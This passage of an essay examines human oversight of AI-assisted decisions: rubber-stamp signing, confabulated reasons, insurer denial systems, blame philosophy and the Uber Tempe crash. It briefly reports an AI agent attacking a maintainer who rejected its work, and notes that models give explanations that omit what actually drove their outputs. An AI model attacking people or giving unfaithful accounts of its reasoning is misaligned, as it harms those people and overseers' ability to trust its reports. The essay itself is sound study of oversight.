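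Under this solution, the idea can come from a machine. If the system points to a payment and the overseer confirms that it was wages, the overseer has a defensible reason for the refusal. But the explanation has to be accurate, and the experiments on AI models showed that a model's explanation may omit what influenced its output. An overseer who trusts such an explanation could sincerely tell the claimant a reason that influenced neither the overseer nor the system.

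Brand and Nannini are too quick to treat reliance on an opaque system as arbitrary. A doctor can sensibly rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry. The agency's overseer could likewise say, "I followed the recommendation because the system is wrong in 3% of cases and people like me are wrong in 8%." That is a real reason, and better than an invented story about the payment. But like the agency's own defence of the system, it doesn't justify this particular refusal, so the tribunal would have to ask someone else for that justification.

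### How long does a signature take?

An overseer needs time to check whether a payment was wages. Allowing for holidays and training, one person might work 220 days a year for seven hours a day, which comes to 92,400 minutes. With 100,000 claims a year, the time available for each is

92,400 × number of overseers ÷ 100,000.

Ten overseers would have just over 9 minutes a claim, long enough to read a bank statement and perhaps notice that the sender of a payment shared the claimant's surname. Two overseers would have about 1 minute 50 seconds a claim and could do little more than read the recommendation. The agency would need 33 overseers to give every claim half an hour.

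It could also have the overseers review only refusals. If the system refused one claim in five, two overseers would again have just over 9 minutes for each refusal, but nobody would check the approvals.

Some organisations have allowed far less time. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks the test or treatment in a claim against a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

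According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials after taking a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna medical director signed a letter telling him that the test was not "medically necessary". The actual reason was that the test and the diagnosis didn't match on a list, and Cigna could have told him so. Confabulation doesn't explain the letter if the former employees are right, because the director had formed no view of the patient and so had no reasons to misremember.

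When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor gave a new reason for the denial, that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no one went without it. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is certainly much simpler than the AI systems discussed so far, but a signature can obscure the role of a simple list in a decision as easily as that of a complicated model.

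Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this interpretation in March 2025. Drozd wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, but dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves. At that stage, he was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible.

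The case has not reached trial. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, lists two remaining named plaintiffs and nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

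### Reasons given at the time

American administrative law does not let an agency defend a decision with reasons it thought of later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a Supreme Court case about the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Commission stopped them from profiting. It said that earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order with arguments based on its regulatory experience. The Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not relied on when it acted.

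Suppose the benefits agency is a US federal agency and tells the claimant that their income is over the limit. In court, it discovers that the payment was a gift, and its lawyers argue that the claimant has too much in savings anyway. Under *Chenery*, the court would not uphold the refusal on that ground. It would normally send the claim back to the agency, which could then consider the savings properly and perhaps refuse again. The Commission did something similar when it issued essentially the same order with new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. The rule makes the agency take responsibility for a new reason before relying on it, but doesn't guarantee the claimant any money.

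*Chenery* gives less protection against an overseer's rationalization. It limits the agency to the reasons it gave at the time, but those reasons need not have influenced anyone. If an AI system drafts a plausible explanation and an overseer signs it a second later, the agency has given its reasons on time. American courts are also reluctant to let lawyers question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been examined about how he had reached a decision. Courts make exceptions, for instance when there is strong evidence of bad faith, but an overseer who sincerely confabulates is not acting in bad faith.

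A forum could find out more from records that the agency made during the decision. For each claim, the agency could keep:

- the data the system used and the exact version of the system, so that an investigator can rerun the claim without the gift;
- the system's recommendation and any reasons it drafted, alongside the overseer's changes;
- the overseer's own provisional decision, entered before the recommendation appeared;
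- the documents the overseer opened, and when.

The provisional decision would be the most useful of these. If the overseer had written "refuse: wages in March" before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation could not have produced that reason. A provisional decision would also take the most work, because the overseer would have to assess every claim from the beginning. The times would be the easiest to fake, since an overseer can open a bank statement without reading it. But if the times show that the overseer never opened the statement, its contents can't have been the reason for the refusal.

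Without such records, people may struggle to prove even that software was involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers have said that no algorithm handled the claims in question, and that patients can find this hard to disprove. In the California case, Judge Drozd dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. Van Terheyden could not have learned from his letter how many other denials the same doctor had signed. ProPublica learned from an internal spreadsheet that she had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

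### Is this a double standard?

People praised the rightmost stockings or the wrong photograph without any AI system being involved. A caseworker who decides claims alone may also invent reasons, perhaps for a decision that came from disliking the tone of a claimant's letter. If so, it would be unfair to reject AI-assisted decisions for a fault that ordinary human decisions share.

The person who made a decision may not know the reasons that produced it, so having a human decide does not guarantee a true explanation. This weakens the argument that only the person who decided can report those reasons. It also suggests that a tribunal should not demand a complete causal explanation from an AI system when it has never demanded one from a caseworker.

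The fact that human decisions can start with a hunch is a poor defence of a hurried signature. A caseworker who starts with a hunch and then spends half an hour on the file tests the stated reason against the evidence, and may find that the evidence doesn't support it. A tribunal can then test the reason again. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't tested the reason for any of them. The relevant difference is whether anyone checked the reason, and a tribunal can ask that about both human and AI-assisted decisions.

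Rationalization can also do more harm when many overseers explain the output of one system. Ten caseworkers working alone would probably not all mistake gifts for income. But the system might make that mistake in every similar claim, and ten overseers might each supply a different plausible reason for refusing. Someone reading the files one at a time could miss the common cause, which the agency could find more easily by rerunning the claims.

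Using another AI model to check the system's recommendations would not necessarily avoid the problem. Wu also tested 15 models by falsely telling them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine corrected the mistake almost every time while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only their choice, without reasons, some did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%.

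## Can the overseer of a more accurate system fairly be blamed?

An overseer can have plenty of time, read every document and report their reasons honestly, and still sign a wrong refusal. Suppose the benefits agency's overseer studies the claimant's bank statement and correctly concludes that the large payment was a gift, but the system recommends refusal. The overseer knows the system gets 3% of claims wrong and people get 8% wrong, so the overseer assumes they have missed something and signs. A tribunal later overturns the refusal. Does the overseer deserve blame?

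The overseer meets the control condition, because they could have overridden the recommendation. It is harder to determine whether they meet the epistemic condition, which concerns what they knew or should have known.

### What must someone know to deserve blame?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses a pilot who starts to take off without noticing that the gust lock, which holds a parked plane's control surfaces in place, is on. The pilot doesn't realise that taking off is wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether this ignorance excuses the pilot.

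Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy take the strictest view. They think people deserve blame only for doing something they consciously believe to be wrong, or for the consequences of an earlier act like that. On this view, the pilot is to blame only if they did something like skip the pre-flight checks while thinking they shouldn't. People seldom act this way, so much everyday blame would be undeserved.

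George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller require less for blame. On their view, the pilot can be to blame if they should have noticed the lock, were capable of noticing it and had a fair opportunity to do so. Their view explains why we might blame someone who burns down a house by forgetting to turn off the stove, even if they had never forgotten before. Levy would object that we can't reasonably expect people to act on a consideration that isn't in their minds.

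Philip Robichaud's position lies between these. Suppose a driver thinks it would be good to check the brake lights but does not think it is a duty. Robichaud argues that the driver can fairly be blamed if the lights fail and someone dies, because the driver had a reason to check and could have acted on it.

An overseer who never opened the bank statement is like the pilot. On the strict view, the overseer is blameless unless they consciously thought it wrong to skip the statement. On Sher's view, whether they are to blame depends largely on whether the agency gave them half an hour or one minute for the claim.

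The overseer who read the statement is a harder case. They knew about the payment and judged it correctly, but believed signing was right because the system was more likely to be correct. They didn't knowingly do wrong, so they have an excuse under the strict view. They also have one under the less strict views, unless a careful person with the same evidence would have trusted their own judgement.

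### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who lacked the relevant knowledge at the time may still be to blame if an earlier choice of theirs left them ignorant. Philosophers call this "tracing". The pilot who skipped the checks is to blame for the crash because of that decision, and an overseer who skipped the training on how the system classifies payments might be to blame for errors they later failed to recognise.

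Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen when they made the earlier choice. Zimmerman requires them to have actually foreseen the consequence, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only that they could reasonably have foreseen that kind of consequence. The overseer who skipped the training couldn't have foreseen this claimant's gift, but could have foreseen that they would miss errors about income.

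Manuel Vargas tests tracing with the story of Jeff, a schoolboy who deliberately becomes more of a jerk because jerks seem popular with girls. Years later, he lays off his employees rudely. Vargas thinks most people would blame Jeff, although Jeff couldn't reasonably have foreseen those layoffs as a teenager. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point.

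An overseer who defers to the system for five years may also gradually lose the skill needed to check it. But Jeff set out to become a jerk, while the overseer lost the skill by deferring, which the accuracy figures gave them reason to do. If the agency told its staff to defer and gave them no practice at deciding claims, it is more natural to trace the loss to the agency's choice than to theirs.

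Daniel Miller raises a problem for views that accept tracing and also treat blameless ignorance as an excuse. People can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses, it should excuse them for the consequences too, so foreseeability alone can't be enough for blame. A tribunal that accepted this argument would have to find that the overseer was at fault for not foreseeing the error, not just that they could have foreseen it.

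### When the overseer and the system disagree

Whether a careful overseer would have overridden the system depends on how often overriding is correct. Assume that every claim has a yes-or-no answer, and that the overseer's errors are independent of the system's, so that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. The agency's 100,000 claims then divide as follows:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
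|---|---|---|
| System right | 89,240 | 7,760 |
| System wrong | 2,760 | 240 |

The overseer and the system disagree on 10,520 claims. The system is right in 7,760 of these (74%) and the overseer in 2,760. An overseer who always defers leaves the system's 3,000 errors in place, while one who always follows their own view makes 8,000. Deferring is the better of these two rules, but the overseer had privately reached the right answer in 2,760 of the 3,000 errors that remain.

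The assumption of independent errors probably overstates how often the overseer is right when the two disagree, because some claims are hard for everyone. Suppose instead that the system and the overseer are both wrong in 2% of claims. Then only the system is wrong in 1,000 claims and only the overseer is wrong in 6,000, so the system is right in 86% of their disagreements.

An overseer who defers to the system has good grounds for doing so but will sometimes sign a refusal they correctly thought was wrong, while one who overrides it will usually be mistaken. A forum that blamed the overseer for every bad outcome would require them to know which disagreements are among the 2,760 where they are right and which are among the 7,760 where the system is.

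Counting errors also gives a wrong refusal the same weight as a wrong payment. Suppose the 74% figure holds for the refusals that the overseer disagrees with. If a wrong refusal does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a wrong payment (7,760 ÷ 2,760), the overseer should pay the claim even though the system is probably right. An overseer who ignored such a difference might deserve blame. But the agency, rather than each overseer, should decide how much worse a wrong refusal is, and defend that decision.

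### How large are real accuracy gaps?

Doctors may face the same dilemma. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* that October. In this system, several AI agents work through a case together, asking questions, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

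If the doctor's and the system's errors on the emergency cases were independent, the system would be right in 82% of the cases where only one of them was right. Both would be wrong in about one case in ten, possibly with different diagnoses. A doctor who disagreed with the system would therefore have good reason to doubt their own answer, but couldn't assume the system's was correct.

The physicians in the study were not the specialists or teams who usually treat the hardest cases, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the results don't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to study that in a hospital.

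Another study tested a model from OpenAI on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their symptoms. But a doctor at the bedside may notice something that isn't in the records, and the model's average accuracy on records doesn't show whether to believe the doctor or the model when that happens.

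### Blame for the case or for the policy?

In each of the 2,760 claims, the overseer read the file, cared about the result and drew the right conclusion. They could be blamed only for not trusting that conclusion. But if nothing available at the time distinguished the claim from the 7,760 in which the overseer's own view was wrong, we can tell only in hindsight that they should have trusted it.

The overseer did know that they might be wronging the claimant, and some philosophers think knowingly taking a moral risk can be enough for blame. Alexander Guerrero, for example, argues that people who know they don't know whether a creature has significant moral status are to blame if they kill it without a weighty reason. His argument doesn't settle the overseer's case, because paying the claim was also risky. Deferring to the system was the smaller risk unless wrong refusals are much worse than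 wrong payments.

It therefore makes more sense to blame the policy of deferring and whoever adopted it, if blame is due at all. The head of the agency can defend that policy on the grounds that it produces fewer errors in total, but a forum can ask whether a third policy would have done better. Under Kiener's theory, the overseer may still owe the claimant an answer without being at fault.

The claimant could object that they are a person, not a share of 10,520 disagreements. The overseer looked at their bank statement and saw the truth. But the overseer also looked at the statements in the 7,760 disagreements where the overseer was wrong, and felt equally sure in some of them. The overseer's 8% error rate already measures how far anyone should trust such impressions.

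The objection is stronger when the overseer knows something about this type of claim. Suppose that 500 claims a year involve a single gift and that the system gets 300 of them wrong. If overseers still err in 8% of these claims, they will be right in 276 of their 292 disagreements with the system, or 95%. Overseers cannot see this weakness from the system's overall error rate of 3%. An overseer who knows about it and signs a refusal anyway can fairly be blamed for that refusal. If the developer knew and told nobody, the overseer has an excuse and the developer bears some of the blame.

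### Would an explanation help?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that overseers often need to know a system's reasons before they can be morally responsible for following its advice. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a Black applicant called April on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think that it isn't. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore not responsible for the discrimination, and putting him in charge of the final decision has not provided anyone to blame for it.

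In another version, Herbert places April among the top three applicants and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision is arbitrary either way. They add that if the system's recommendation had matched Herbert's judgment, it would have been pointless.

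Judging by the benefits figures, agreement seems more useful than this. If their errors are independent, the overseer and the system agree on 89,480 claims and are wrong on only 240 of them (0.3%), so the agency can use agreement to identify claims it can safely leave alone.

To settle disagreements, Baum and colleagues want systems to state the considerations they relied on and how much weight each had. An overseer could then find out which of two things had gone wrong:

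- **A disagreement of fact:** the system treats the payment as wages, while the overseer can see that it came from the claimant's sister.
- **A disagreement of relation:** both treat the payment as a gift, but they differ over whether a single gift should count as income.

It might not be enough for the system to report that it would have paid the claim if not for the payment. In the example from Baum and colleagues, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended her without the bribe, he can't tell whether it treated the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour.

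In a footnote, Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes settle the disagreement by comparing his track record with the system's. They reply that the two records may be equally good or unknown. This reply is fair for hiring, where a company rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected would have performed. It doesn't apply to the benefits overseer, who knows both error rates and can work out that the system is right in 74% of disagreements.

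An explanation could still help that overseer by showing that this claim is an exception to the 74%. If the system's explanation is that it counted the sister's transfer as wages, the overseer has a specific reason to override it, and signing the refusal would be hard to excuse. However, the reason any AI model gives for its output may not be the real one.

Baum and colleagues also want a human to make the final decision because the people who built or bought the system may have done nothing wrong. They think it would still be desirable for someone to bear responsibility for an individual biased decision, even if the system was the best available. That is a weak reason to blame an overseer, who may have relied on the system for the same good reasons as the people who bought it. Baum and colleagues accept that full automation may sometimes be justified despite the gap in responsibility, for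 instance if driverless cars proved clearly safer than human drivers.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
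- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. On this account, the conditions that make blame fair also help make oversight effective. If an agency gives its overseers one minute per claim, they are less able to catch errors and, for the same reason, less blameworthy for missing them.

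High accuracy can undermine these conditions. When a system almost never fails, the person watching it can rationally turn to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. It would be unfair to blame that person as if attention were only a matter of effort.

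The overseer in one of the 2,760 claims has causal power, self-control and good intentions. But they don't know which action would reduce the risk of error, and the accuracy figures suggest that signing would. They therefore seem to lack epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge is enough, and say that it depends on the context.

One design they describe would use human judgement only where it is more likely to help. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set contains only "refuse", the system decides. If it contains both "pay" and "refuse", a person decides. Blaming that person for a careless decision would be fairer, because they would not be contradicting a confident and more accurate system.

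A follow-up, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), draws on workshops and on research into job satisfaction. It stresses that overseers need to be able to influence the system in ways that matter to their goals, and argues that a motivating job may make them more likely to have good intentions. Besides overriding a recommendation, the benefits overseer might be able to mark the payment as a gift, have the system reassess the claim, and see whether the recommendation changes.

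### When should an overseer stop deferring?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that people should replace their own reasons with the conclusions of a more reliable system. The argument is that the system has the better track record, so any compromise between its judgement and a person's will lower accuracy. The claims involving gifts are a counterexample. An overseer who overrode the system only when they disagreed with it about those claims would correct 276 errors and introduce 16, reducing total errors from 3,000 to 2,740.

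Lange proposes instead that people should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The person has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

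Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for deference, even by default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and ways for users to detect the cases in which they should not defer to it.

The overseer's private view that the system is wrong isn't one of the exceptions. One overseer with an error rate of 8%, against the system's 3%, is not a comparably reliable authority. The exceptions concern things a less accurate person can still notice, so they help identify what an overseer can fairly be blamed for neglecting.

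### Duties that survive superior accuracy

One such duty is to know the system's limits. If the developer tested it only on employees' claims, its 3% error rate is weak evidence of how accurately it will judge a claim from a self-employed fisherman whose income varies with the season. An overseer can see that this claim falls outside the tests without being able to judge it better than the system. If they ignored instructions that described this limit, we can trace blame back to that choice, but not if the agency never passed the instructions on.

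Overseers can also watch for malfunctions. Suppose the system normally refuses one claim in five. After a software update, it refuses 60 of the next 200 claims from customers of one bank, when about 40 would be normal. The probability of at least that many refusals by chance alone is less than one in a thousand. An overseer could notice this without knowing the right answer to any of the 200 claims, provided the agency shows them the totals.

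Recurring errors create a similar duty. The first time the system counts a gift as income, the overseer may reasonably assume they have misunderstood the rules. By the tenth time, especially if tribunals have overturned some of the refusals, they have evidence of a fault. They would be to blame if they kept signing without reporting it, even though the system remains more accurate overall.

The duty to escalate covers the cases where the overseer disagrees but has no special evidence. Suppose that every disagreement goes to a second overseer, who judges the claim without seeing the earlier answers, and that the agency overrides the system only if both overseers disagree with it. If the system and the two overseers make independent errors, the agency would override the system in about 3,160 claims and be right in 80% of them. It would correct 2,539 errors and introduce 621, reducing the total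 from 3,000 to 1,082. At half an hour each, the 10,520 second reviews would require fewer than four extra staff.

The benefit depends on the second overseer making mistakes on different claims from the first. If the second overseer repeated half of the first's mistakes, the system would be right in 60% of the claims where both disagreed with it, and overriding it in those claims would raise the total number of errors to 4,240. Colleagues who learned the rules from the same flawed manual might repeat each other's mistakes in this way. The agency would do better to refer disagreements to someone with different information, such as an official who can phone the claimant to ask who sent the money.

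The overseer who recognised the gift but signed the refusal may therefore deserve blame for telling nobody, though not for trusting the system. Even that blame depends on whether the agency gave them someone to tell.

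## Who is blamed in practice, and does the threat of blame improve oversight?

Prosecutors, journalists and employers often blame someone for an accident before anyone has worked out who could have prevented it. When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which damages their reputation and protects the technology's.

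One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors, not those of the control room's designers.

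Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault. The technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned was patients' reports of pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

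### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

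| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, so it relied on Vasquez to act. |
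| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer. |

Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed:

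- Uber's system switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it took control. In simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).
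- A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.
- The division that tested the cars had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*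 (2023) reports.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could have put her phone away. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had good reason to expect it, because the company had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018. Uber paid the family and explained its actions to investigators, but Vasquez was the only person to face a criminal penalty.

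### Other ways to move the blame

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "accountability displacement" for shifting accountability away from the people who should bear it. Drawing on 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they describe several forms of it. In "nominal responsibility", someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. In "blame deflection", a company uses disclaimers, terms of service or design choices to pass responsibility to other companies, to its users or to the AI system. The interviews suggest that professionals recognise these patterns, but they can't show how common the patterns are.

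People may also blame the machine or even take its side. After the OpenClaw agent attacked the software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, the maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. First impressions may have mattered in Tempe too, where television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down.

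An organisation can also deflect blame by stressing that humans were in charge. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, discuss a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who died allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that is true, the reviewers can be asked to explain their decisions, but if they routinely followed the algorithm, the same defence would put them in the moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

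### Whom do people blame in experiments?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in which British and American participants read about a person and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. Three versions of the story gave these average ratings:

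| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking banks, and it does. | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks. | 50 | 74 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack banks. | 94 | About 25 |

Participants blamed the AI more than its user when the AI itself chose the crime, but they blamed a human who made the same choice even more.

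Adding other parties to the story reduced the blame on the user. When participants also read about a developer that had skipped security tests, they blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of blame. If the public judges organisations the same way, a benefits agency could attract less blame by describing its system as a chain of separate products.

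*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found less difference in how people blame humans and machines. Its three studies, with 628 participants, described harms involving a human and a machine acting independently, in settings such as driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm more than whichever had followed it, and this gap was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. These results don't necessarily contradict Carro and Lagnado, because people might blame humans more than machines overall and still add the same amount of blame for breaking a norm.

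Neither paper tested a situation in which an employee is told to check a system that somebody else chose. Carro and Lagnado also told participants exactly what each party had contributed, but people following a real accident in the news may learn about the operator's conduct months before they learn about the company's.

### Do explanations draw blame away from people?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that AI systems that explain their decisions could make it harder to hold humans responsible, although many people hope they will make it easier. We often blame people for acting on bad reasons. A system that gives reasons for its decision looks like something that acts on reasons, so people may blame it instead of the developer. They may also blame the person the decision was about. If the benefits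 agency's system explained that it refused the claim because a payment counted as income, an observer might think the claimant could have avoided the refusal by better documenting that the payment was a gift.

Three of the same researchers tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, a simple explanation made no difference to how much participants blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. If the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. These results are evidence against the 2022 prediction, at least for simple explanations, and suggest that an explanation can direct blame towards humans if it reveals something they should have prevented.

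How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming machines made sense. Those who thought so blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

Killoran and Park think institutions should treat blame aimed at an AI system as evidence of what went wrong, even though the system can't be responsible. Complaints such as "I don't know how it works" point to a lack of transparency. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people have lost authority they should have had, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests the system has crossed a moral line. Sorting complaints this way could help the benefits agency decide what to investigate. But if blame for machines depends mainly on people's prior attitudes to them, as the 2023 studies found, the number of people blaming the system is weak evidence of how badly it failed.

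### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

Overseers might work more carefully if they feel responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of choices people have affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or only four, two or one.

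In the first nine videos, the available actions always included the correct one. Participants with one option avoided more crashes and decided faster than those with two, four or six, who did about equally well. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with one option felt less responsible than each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

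Participants with one option could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time, so their success came from the simulated AI, which was always right. The accuracy result therefore does not mean that people choose better when they feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues also measured feelings of responsibility after the crash, but did not measure whether those feelings had made anyone more careful.

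The result about responsibility is more troubling for human oversight. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, but participants who had chosen between two useless actions felt as responsible as those who had chosen among six. An agency could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by giving them choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" and think oversight based on them should not satisfy the EU's AI Act. They also ask whether the law should require an overseer at all if performance improves only when that person has no real choice. An overseer with a single permitted action can do little except approve it, and participants rejected their only option in 22 of about 700 decisions.

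### Does expecting to answer make people more careful?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people decide when they expect to justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability does not reliably improve judgement. It is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion, and if the audience:

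- has views they don't know;
- is interested in accuracy;
- cares how they decided, not only what happened;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

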